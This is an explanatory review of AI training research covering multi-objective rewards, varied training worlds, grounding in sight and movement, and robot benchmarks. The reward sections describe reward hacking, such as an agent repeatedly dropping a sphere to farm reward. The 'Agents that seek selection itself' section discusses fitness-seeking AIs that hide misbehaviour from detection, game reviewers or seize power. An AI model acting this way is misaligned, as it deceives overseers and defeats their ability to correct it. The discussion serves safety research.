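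In the task with two totals, the totals started at 110 and 120. In one run, Claude divided its 10 units at each step fairly evenly at first, but from the eleventh step it gave them all to the first objective. The totals finished at 1,076 and 154. Claude earned about 254 points in rewards for the two totals and lost more than 21,000 to the penalty for imbalance. It would have earned about 337 points with no penalty if it had given the first objective all 10 units once and then divided the units equally at every later step. An explicit hint about balance improved performance but did not eliminate the failures.

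Misunderstanding the rules doesn't seem to explain these results. In another run, GPT-4o mini kept both variables in range for about 40 steps before one drifted more than 200 units above its target. Both models could also wait for a variable to fall when there was only one to manage. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several possible causes, which the experiment doesn't separate. The models may copy their own recent actions or fall back on maximising when uncertain. Training on weighted sums may have taught them to neglect objectives, and long, repetitive sessions may shift their internal state.

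The study also doesn't test training on a vector reward, because the models only read the rewards in their prompts. Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose training with diminishing returns and bounded targets as a remedy, but they haven't tried it on language models. They publish examples and raw logs instead of average scores because, Pihlakas explains, different runs may neglect different objectives and averages would hide these failures. A count of failed runs would avoid that problem and show how common the failures were. Both models tested date from 2024, and much more capable ones have since appeared, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

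### Keeping safety out of the sum

Separate objectives don't protect safety if training adds them together. For example, the weighted sum that favoured speed ranked the least safe delivery robot first.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by keeping safety constraints separate from the objectives that a user can weigh against each other. The user can choose only among policies that meet the constraints, so a stronger preference for speed can't justify breaking one. Unlike the self-adjusting penalty, which let an unsafe robot win some rounds, this method aims for zero violations by the final policy and by every policy the agent tries while learning. However, the constraints limit cost averaged over chance events, either for a single step or for a whole attempt, so an unlucky attempt could still exceed the limit.

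Someone still has to choose the limits, and setting a maximum accident risk is as much a value judgement as setting a weight. Bounded goals may require even more choices. Each variable in *BioBlue* has a target, an acceptable range and a penalty rate, so ten such variables would need 30 numbers. The review cycle lets people revise these choices when they turn out badly, but it doesn't make the first choice easier.

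### More measures, more loopholes

Any proxy in a reward can have a loophole. If each proxy has an independent 5% chance of a serious loophole, a reward with ten proxies has about a 40% chance of at least one.

The damage a loophole can do depends on how the scores are combined. If ten scores have no upper limit, an enormous score on one can make up for failing the other nine. If each has a maximum of 1, cheating on one can add at most 1 point out of 10. Bounding the scores limits the damage, but it isn't enough to prevent reward hacking, as the bare guesses in Li and colleagues' experiments show.

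*BioBlue* can't settle whether several objectives reduce reward hacking, since its tasks give the model no way to score well by behaving badly.

### Agents that seek selection itself

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a danger that adding objectives may not remove. Training strengthens behaviour that scores well, whatever the motive. A delivery AI could score well because it cares about fast and safe deliveries, or because it cares only about its score. A fitness-seeker is an AI whose goal is to be selected, or something closely tied to selection, such as reward. The essay argues that this goal is a plausible result of training because it is simple and useful in every training task.

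This argument doesn't depend on how many parts the score has. An AI can aim for a good score under the Chebyshev rule if training uses that rule to combine speed and safety, or aim to be chosen if people select from a set of policies.

Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" for detecting some fitness-seekers. Developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own training in an isolated environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about its current reward should accept if it believes the offer, even when accepting means it won't be deployed. An AI that wants influence after deployment should refuse to avoid detection. Developers who keep training away the misbehaviour they notice may therefore end up with an AI that misbehaves in ways they can't detect. The review-and-adjust cycle has the same weakness, because repeated adjustments can favour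 policies that only look good to reviewers.

The essay's argument is theoretical. It says that fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise, although it reports signs of reward-seeking in some current models. It also suggests that the timing of rewards could matter. When different actions in an attempt have different returns, training may favour an AI that chooses each action only for that action's own return. Such an AI might be less dangerous because seizing power would take many coordinated actions, though it might still coordinate them. A designer can divide rewards among actions in this way without using several objectives.

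Redwood Research also recommends keeping some high-quality measures out of training and using them only as checks. This can reveal reward hacking whether the training reward is one number or a list. *Rubric Dropout*, for example, kept the gold score out of training, and that score fell while the proxy score rose. Such a check becomes less reliable if developers keep changing the training until the agent passes it.

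## Do more varied training worlds produce more capable agents?

The argument in *Reward is enough* depends on the world being complex. A squirrel, for example, needs memory and foresight only if food is hard to find and keep. Experiments since 2021 have found that varied training worlds usually make artificial agents more capable, but mainly at handling whatever varied in training, so an agent that has never encountered a hole it can't climb out of may walk into one.

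### The same reward in different worlds

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 2,000 papers, distinguishes an environment from a task. The environment is the set of possible states, the available actions and the rules for how actions change the state. The task adds a reward, a starting point and a time limit. One maze can therefore be the environment for several tasks, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding traps.

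A reward can also stay the same while the environment changes. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a player rewarded for being near a purple sphere. If the player starts next to the sphere, it only has to stand still. If the sphere is out of sight, the player has to search for it, and if the sphere is rolling, the player has to intercept it.

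In one fixed world, an agent can earn this reward by memorising a route. If the layout changes with every attempt, the agent has to learn to search. But variety doesn't close loopholes in the reward. In one of Stooke and colleagues' tests, the agent earned reward whenever a sphere was neither on the bottom floor nor in the agent's grip. An agent trained in a huge range of worlds kept picking the sphere up and dropping it, collecting reward while it fell. A later version of the agent pinned the sphere against a wall halfway up a slope, which was closer to what the designers had in mind.

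### Hundreds of thousands of games

Stooke and colleagues at DeepMind ran these tests in XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. A goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a yellow sphere or seeing an opponent. The agent receives its goal and a first-person view of the world as input. It earns 1 point for every time step in which it meets the goal, up to 900 points in two minutes. XLand can generate more than $10^{16}$ layouts of one common size and more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. The agent trained on about 700,000 games.

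The researchers then tested it on 11,746 tasks held out of training. It earned some reward in 95% of them, and the rest turned out to be impossible even for a person, such as making an unwilling opponent hold an object. Earning some reward is easy, since one point out of 900 is enough. For a stricter measure, the researchers compared its score in each game with the best that a fixed group of earlier agents could achieve. Its median score was 112% of that benchmark, and it reached at least 82% in nine games out of ten.

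Some skills carried over to games the agent had never practised. It got steadily better at hide and seek during training, which was not one of its training games, though it had practised related goals such as keeping another player in view.

The agent's failures also came from its training worlds, which never contained a place it couldn't get out of. When a chasm lay between the agent and its target, the agent fell in and stayed there. It once reached a high platform by throwing a slab against the edge and freezing it in place as a ramp, but it failed at tasks that required several ramps.

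The researchers also gave the agent 30 minutes of extra training on individual hand-made tasks. Its average score rose from 39% of the 900-point maximum to 77%, while a new agent with the same 30 minutes reached only 9%. Broad training gave the first agent a head start, but that agent had also trained for far longer, so this comparison can't separate the effect of varied training from the effect of more training.

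### How an automatic curriculum picks tasks

Most randomly generated tasks teach an agent little, because it either always fails or always succeeds. An automatic curriculum looks for tasks in between. Stooke and colleagues' version works like this:

1. Generate a candidate task.
2. Have the agent attempt it ten times, and have a policy that acts at random do the same.
3. Reject the task if the random policy scores well.
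4. Reject it if the agent doesn't reliably beat the random policy.
5. Reject it if the agent already scores highly.
6. Train on the tasks that remain, and keep testing new ones as the agent improves.

Suppose the random policy must average below 5 points, the agent must beat it by more than 2 points in all ten attempts, and the agent must never score above 450. With invented scores, four candidates might fare as follows:

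| Task | Random policy's average | Agent's range | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near a sphere that starts beside the agent | 300 | 880–900 | Reject, because random actions are enough |
| Find a sphere in an open room | 2 | 500–850 | Reject, because the agent has mastered it |
| Find a sphere behind a wall | 1 | 40–300 | Accept |
| Build a ramp to reach a sphere | 0 | 0 | Reject for now, because it is too hard |

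The right thresholds change during training, so Stooke and colleagues trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds, and replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones. They measured each agent's fitness by its scores at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of its results. One agent could replace another only if it Pareto-dominated the other on these three numbers. An agent with scores of (0, 0.1, 0.9) could not replace one with (0.2, 0.3, 0.6), so excellent results in half the games couldn't make up for failure in the others.

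Choosing the tasks mattered more than evolving the thresholds. Removing the curriculum lowered the 10th-percentile score by about 65%, while keeping the curriculum but no longer copying and altering agents lowered it by about 20%.

DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes another method, which keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks on which the agent's predictions of reward are least accurate. It measures this by the size of the prediction error $\delta_t$, which many neuroscientists think dopamine signals. A fifth of the time, the agent trains on a task from the archive. Otherwise it tries a new task, which replaces the archived task with the smallest error if its own error is larger. Both this method and a version of the ten-attempt filter clearly beat choosing tasks at random, and both selected harder tasks as the agent improved. But a large error doesn't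 always mean there is something to learn. If the outcome of a task depends on luck, the error stays large however long the agent trains.

### Separating variety from quantity

AdA, the agent in the 2023 work, faced an extended XLand with hidden rules. For example, two objects might vanish when they touched and leave a third in their place. AdA had several tries at each task. Its network's parameters stayed fixed during a test, but its memory carried over between tries, so it could experiment first and use what it found later. Its scores rose with extra tries on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks.

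On 30 hand-made tasks, AdA improved about as quickly as human players, although the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't. One required pushing two objects together using a third, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand.

The same work includes a fairly clean test of variety. Agents of the same size trained for 25 billion steps on a pool of either 200 million or 25 billion tasks, so neither longer training nor a bigger network can explain a difference between the pools. Agents with the larger pool did better on new tasks, and the difference was greater for the larger of the two network sizes tested.

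Either pool holds far more tasks than an agent could try. AdA attempted each accepted task in 30 episodes of one to six tries, and each try lasted 75 to 300 steps, so 25 billion steps cover only about 1.2 million tasks. The pools differ in how often worlds and games repeat. The smaller pool combines 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, so an agent would meet each world about 300 times on average. The larger pool combines 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, so it would meet each world only about 25 times. The larger pool's benefit may therefore come from making layouts and rules harder to memorise.

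Another experiment kept the number of games at 50,000 but replaced the 4,000 varied worlds with an empty room in which only the objects' starting positions changed. There were 5,000 sets of positions, so the total number of tasks was slightly higher. In the empty room, networks with more than 42 million parameters in their main component did worse than smaller ones, while in the varied worlds performance kept improving up to 75 million, the largest size compared. This suggests that large networks can fail to benefit from their extra capacity when the training world is simple. However, the researchers tested each group of agents only in its own kind of world, and the two groups had learned from different teacher agents early in training.

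### Video games and generated worlds

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that plays video games from screen images, using a keyboard and mouse. The agent is built on Gemini, Google's language and image model, and learned first from recordings of human players and then by reinforcement learning. It trained in seven commercial games and three research environments. In Minecraft, which was not one of them, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed tasks in two.

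This improvement provides little evidence about the effect of variety, because SIMA 1 had already trained on nearly all of the same games. The main change was the addition of Gemini, which brought general knowledge, including knowledge of Minecraft. With that knowledge but no training on gameplay, the two Gemini models in the study succeeded on only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the ten training worlds.

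Learning to play games also made SIMA 2 worse at some other tasks. After training, it scored 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a programming test, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on difficult science questions. The developers had mixed some of Gemini's original training data with the gameplay to limit such losses. Luo and colleagues call it interference when learning one kind of task makes an agent worse at another.

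SIMA 2 also trained in worlds generated by Genie 3, a neural network that turns a description or an image into a scene an agent can move through. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model watched video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts. It practised in urban scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and the researchers tested it in natural scenes, on tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones.

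The skill clearly carried over to scenes that looked quite different, although nearly all the tasks involved navigation. The experiment did not include an agent that practised for as long in a single scene, so the contribution of variety is unknown.

### Environments for language-model agents

Developers of language models now build large collections of training environments, such as puzzle generators and simulated software tools. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean three things: more attempts in the same environment, more tasks under the same rules, and new worlds with new rules. It focuses mainly on the third, because language-model agents' performance often collapses when the rules change.

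*RLVE* (2025) provides the best-controlled comparison. Each of its environments generates problems with answers that a program can check, and adjusts the problems' difficulty to the model. The researchers trained four language models on nested collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, kept the rest of the set-up identical, and tested the models on 50 environments that were in none of the collections. Larger collections consistently gave better results for all four models. The test environments came from the same family of automatically checkable problems, so the result may not extend to less structured work.

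*EnvFactory* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tool use, where a model calls software functions over several turns of conversation. Three Qwen3 models improved as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The second gain was smaller, which the paper interprets as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so one would expect a smaller gain even if each new environment were equally useful.

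Variety can sometimes make up for having less data. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on either 25,000 real programming-contest problems or 20,000 synthetic problems divided among four kinds of exercise. The model trained on the synthetic set did better on mathematics, which neither set covered, and on programming problems when it had ten tries. The sets also differed in where their problems came from, so the variety of exercises may not be the only cause.

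Varied training worlds don't guarantee that an agent learns to adapt. In the varied Hopper worlds, the agent trained on a single reward learned one way of moving and fell over in the worst conditions.

### What an agent must know to reach many goals

A mathematical result helps to explain why a wide range of tasks might produce general knowledge. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can reach a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned a world model. This model is an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state.

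The agent's goals are sequences of up to $n$ steps, such as "get the key, then open the door", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can then work out each probability with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

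The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose a robot will push a stiff door ten times, and each push has a 70% chance of opening it. The robot succeeds if it turns left first and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it turns right first and the door opens more than $k$ times. If $k=6$, turning right is the better bet, with a 65% chance of success. If $k=7$, turning left is better, with 62%. A robot that always makes the better bet therefore switches from right to left between $k=6$ and $k=7$, and an observer can infer from this that each push works about 70% of the time.

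Longer goals require more accurate knowledge. With $P=0.7$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error can be as large as 0.23 if $n=10$ but only 0.07 if $n=100$. But for an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the error at $n=100$ can still be as large as about 0.005, five times the true value, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions and still be badly wrong about rare accidents.

Agents that optimize only the result of their next action don't need a world model. To make a light come on immediately, an agent has to identify the button most likely to work, but it doesn't need to estimate how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, even if it always chooses the best action.

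The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent has at least two actions and sees the whole state, and that it can get from any state to any other. XLand breaks some of these assumptions, since an agent can't see through walls and may not be able to leave a chasm. Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agent learned to reach longer goals, the model they extracted from its behaviour became more accurate, even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

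The theorem implies that an agent which has become capable through training on many goals must have the knowledge. It doesn't show that such training will produce a capable agent, or whether the agent uses the knowledge to plan.

It also covers many goals in only one world. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that an agent needs to know cause and effect to cope with enough changes to the world, which is a stronger requirement. Suppose a switch turns on a light and a bell together. To achieve any goal involving them, an agent only needs to know what the switch does. If someone removes the light, the agent also needs to know whether the light was triggering the bell. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) extends this work to agents that aren't told which task or world they are in. They have to work it out from experience, so their memory has to contain the relevant knowledge, as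 AdA's did when it discovered hidden rules.

### Many tasks are already many objectives

Training on many tasks, each with its own success signal, is a form of multi-objective training. If task $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the attempts and the agent's average score on it is $J_i$, training maximises

$$J=\sum_i p_i J_i$$

This is a weighted sum, and the mix of tasks sets the weights. If half of all attempts involve finding objects and a tenth involve building ramps, an improvement in finding objects counts five times as much as an equal improvement in building ramps. An automatic curriculum changes these weights during training, as some language model training methods do with their reward weights. The agent still receives one number per attempt, but in XLand its input also includes the goal being scored, so it can learn a different behaviour for each goal.

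Many experiments on variety therefore change the objectives along with the worlds. Each environment added in *RLVE* brings new problems and a new definition of success, and AdA's larger pool had more worlds but also ten times as many games. The empty-room experiment comes closest to testing the effect of the world alone, because both groups had the same number of games with the same kinds of goals and rules. Repeating it with the same teacher for both groups, and testing every agent in both kinds of world, would give a much clearer answer.

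## Do sight, sound and movement add abilities that text does not?

The agents in XLand saw their worlds and moved through them, while many language models have learned from text alone. In experiments so far, training on images has improved spatial reasoning, even on questions that contain only text, but has done much less for other kinds of reasoning. These results support a narrower claim than some researchers' belief that a system without senses can't really understand what it writes about. Skilled movement is a separate ability, and current models are far worse at it than at mathematics.

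### The grounding argument

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more unknown symbols, so he argued that some words must get their meaning from the senses. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. They imagined an octopus that listens in on an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to imitate their messages. When an islander asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

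*Conceptual coherence for concrete categories in humans* argues that sensory and motor experience gives people's concrete concepts a stable core that language models lack. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) call text a lossy compression of reality that leaves out much of its physics and geometry. The group includes Yann LeCun and Saining Xie, two prominent supporters of training on visual data.

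They also argue that the senses supply plenty of training signals. The next frame of a video shows whether an agent predicted it correctly, so nobody has to design a reward. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about $10^{14}$ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. But much of this is repetition, because neighbouring moments look almost identical, and learning to predict text doesn't require a designed reward either.

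Some researchers think an agent has to act as well as watch. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards, only the kittens that had walked behaved normally in tests of depth perception.

Critics reply that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models can learn these relations from text, and so capture important parts of meaning. Marina Bedny and her colleagues provided some support for this view when they found that people born blind judge the similarity of words such as "peek" and "stare" much as sighted people do. However, people born blind have other senses, so this finding doesn't show that a system can do without any senses. Current language models also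 give sensible advice about bears, because people have written so much about bears.

### A view that moves with the agent

Supporters of grounding can cite an earlier paper by Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (2019). They taught an agent to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed, then told it to put each of the other seven on the bed, which it had never done. They ran the same task in three simulated worlds that gave the agent different views.

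| What the agent saw | Success in training | Success with new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole grid, from above | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Part of the grid, centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| A 3D room, in first person | 0.99 | 0.63 |

Most of the improvement came from centring the view on the agent. When the view moves with the agent, an object one square to its left always appears in the same place in the image. With a fixed view, the same situation looks different in every part of the grid, so the agent has more to learn before it can reuse a skill. Hiding part of the grid alone did not help as much. Each condition had only five trained agents, and the results varied widely, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

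A second test compared an agent that could move with a classifier that saw one still image. Both had to pick out objects, such as a red ball, whose combination of colour and shape they had not seen in training. The agent was right every time, while the classifier scored 0.80. But the agent had also seen many more images, including close-ups. Training a classifier on frames recorded by a moving agent would show whether the agent gained anything by choosing its own movements.

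Both tests measure how well an agent applies familiar words in new combinations. They compare different ways of seeing, so they can't show what an agent would lose without sight. Variety in the training tasks also had a large effect. When the agent had to find "not a box", for example, its success with new objects rose from 0.40 to 0.78 when the training instructions for "not" covered 100 objects instead of 6.

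### Where models' concepts differ from people's

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared language models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's. The ratings covered qualities such as how pleasant a word is, how strongly people experience the thing it names by smell, and how much they use their hands with it. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of the researchers work, the models matched people best on qualities unrelated to the senses or movement, less well on sensory qualities, and worst on movement.

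The grounding argument predicts this pattern. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, also matched people more closely than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained on text alone. That comparison is weaker evidence, because GPT-4 and Gemini were also newer and more capable in other ways.

The study measured how closely models' concepts resemble human ones, not what the models can do. A model could misjudge how strongly people associate football with using their feet and still explain the offside rule correctly.

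### Does seeing improve reasoning about text?

A fairer test is to train similar models with and without images. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of six sizes on 250 billion tokens of text. They also trained some versions on up to 75 billion tokens of images and accompanying text. Average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks was about the same with and without the images.

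Spatial reasoning was the exception. The models trained on images did consistently better on questions that described mazes and maps entirely in words. The difference was marginal for the two smallest models, which used 71 and 128 million parameters at a time, but substantial for the largest, which used 3 billion.

The models with images had up to 30% more training, some of it on captions. The extra training alone is unlikely to explain the benefit, since it should have raised the other scores too. But captions often describe where things are, so some of the benefit may have come from the words. Training a model on the captions without the pictures would test this.

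Other work suggests that the images themselves matter. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that models solving spatial problems in text rely on internal structures that visual training introduced or strengthened. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), a small model was trained on a retrieval task about coloured shapes, first in text, then with images, and finally with a mixture of the two. Training with images helped it generalise better on the text version. Practice with longer inputs could explain some of this improvement, because images take up more tokens than text, but adding meaningless tokens to the text produced a smaller gain.

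Visual data did little harm to language in these experiments. Wu and colleagues estimate that, at the highest share of images, a model needs about 17% more total computation to predict text as well as a text-only model. Tong and colleagues trained on equal amounts of text and other data. Adding video slightly improved predictions of ordinary web text, while adding captioned images made them slightly worse. The team suspects this is because the captions are worded differently from ordinary prose.

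A few results hint at wider benefits. In *Long Grounded Thoughts* (2025), training on visual problems raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad text-only test of knowledge and reasoning, by 4.07 points. The same model improved by 3.02 points on questions about music, but by less than a point on speech and other sounds. However, the training examples included long written chains of reasoning, which alone could explain the gain on text.

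### Text can improve reasoning about pictures and sound

Skills also transfer from text to images. *Magistral* (2025) describes how the developer Mistral used reinforcement learning on text problems alone to train models that could already process images. Scores on most visual tests held steady or rose. On a version of the MMMU-Pro test that presents its questions as images, the score rose by 12 points to 52.1%. The largest gains were on science questions that call for reasoning in words.

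*Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning practice on text alone improved models' reasoning about combined sound and video more than a full course of audio-visual training did, and took less computation. A shorter round of audio-visual training afterwards helped restore the models' perception. This fits the finding in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) that, when a model has already had good reasoning training on text, reinforcement learning with images mainly improves its perception.

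A model can often learn to reason from text and apply that reasoning to what it sees or hears, but it still has to extract the facts from the image or recording. In one *Gym-V* (2026) puzzle, an agent has to find the longest path through a network. An agent that saw only the picture made little progress. With a written caption added, it quickly came close to the best possible score, which shows that its difficulty was in reading the picture rather than planning the path.

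Even the best models make this kind of mistake. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* gives the example of listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text questions. The exam consists of questions that some model had already got wrong, so it concentrates on known weaknesses. The tested models had trained on images, so their errors show that visual training doesn't guarantee reliable sight.

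### Is watching enough?

Tong and colleagues also tested whether a model must practise taking actions to predict their effects. The model received four frames from a robot's camera and a movement, such as a step forward and a turn, and predicted the next view. It then used its predictions to plan routes. Doubling the robot data helped moderately, but adding the same amount of ordinary video helped more.

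In another experiment, the total amount of training was fixed while the share of robot data varied. Performance was already competitive with 1% robot data, and larger shares added almost nothing. The model needed a few examples to connect commands with changes in the view, but it could learn most of the rest by watching.

This counts against the strong claim that physical common sense has to come from acting, at least for predicting how a scene will look. The kittens had the harder task of using what they saw to guide their own bodies.

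### What robots can and can't do

In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested nine language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. The models wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine models got full marks for finding their way through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed only five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf successfully, the robot pressed the box between its palms instead of gripping it.

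The software that connects the model to the robot also affects the results. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts. With the same model and better control software, it succeeded in all 10, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) compared several kinds of control. Language models completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks when they moved a simulated arm step by step. They did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. But the vision-language-action model usually did better without a supervisor. The language models were most useful on tasks that the vision-language-action model couldn't do alone.

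Direct control has since improved. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, briefly had the highest average score on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialised robot models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that Astra excelled at tasks such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones such as putting tubes in a rack. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths. General training seems to help a robot work out what to do, while practice with movement helps it act accurately.

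This division may not last. On one NVIDIA robot leaderboard, a system based on a language model succeeds in 86.0% of attempts, compared with 49.2% for the best listed vision-language-action model. The systems receive different sensor data, so the gap doesn't isolate what either kind of training contributes. Speed is another limitation. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* notes that Astra pauses for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, which is too slow for most real tasks.

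The best evidence from real factories comes from training on movement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* is a vision-language-action model announced in November 2026. In a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz plants, a humanoid robot running the system moved metal brackets from bins of loose parts to trays, in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026). If that rate applies to each bracket, a robot handling 500 in a shift would fail about 20 times. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that one of the company's directors expects the last 4% to be difficult.

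According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), the training also included 5,000 hours of manipulation data that give different robots a shared sense of touch, so one robot can use what another has learned. Training the same model without these data would show how much touch contributes.

The factory robots had a few weeks of additional training, so their success doesn't show that they could do unfamiliar work. Epoch AI warns that most robot demonstrations involve specific tasks in specific settings, so the skills may not transfer. Athletic displays can be misleading too. The robotics researcher Karol Hausman points out in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) that picking up a Coke can may be harder for a robot than acrobatics.

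### Mathematics without a body

In November 2026, Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* contrasts this proof with robots that still struggle to fold a bedsheet.

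The proof is strong evidence that a system can reach the highest level of abstract reasoning without a body. This counts against the view that general intelligence has to begin with movement, but less against the view that physical skills need physical experience. A computer can check every step of a proof, and mathematicians have written a great deal about how to find one. But much of what people know about folding a sheet is physical skill that few have tried to describe.

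The linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez argued in 2000 that mathematics comes from bodily experience. For example, people think of a set as a container and of numbers as points along a path. Claude's success shows that a mathematician doesn't need such experience firsthand. But Claude learned from books and papers by people with bodies, so it may have inherited ideas that came from their experience. Its proof can't show whether anyone without a body would have invented mathematics.

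The proof also does not show that sight is irrelevant, because Claude's training included images. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a clearer example, since it learned to solve competition mathematics problems from text alone. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that if images help with mathematics, they are most likely to help with problems about space, such as geometry.
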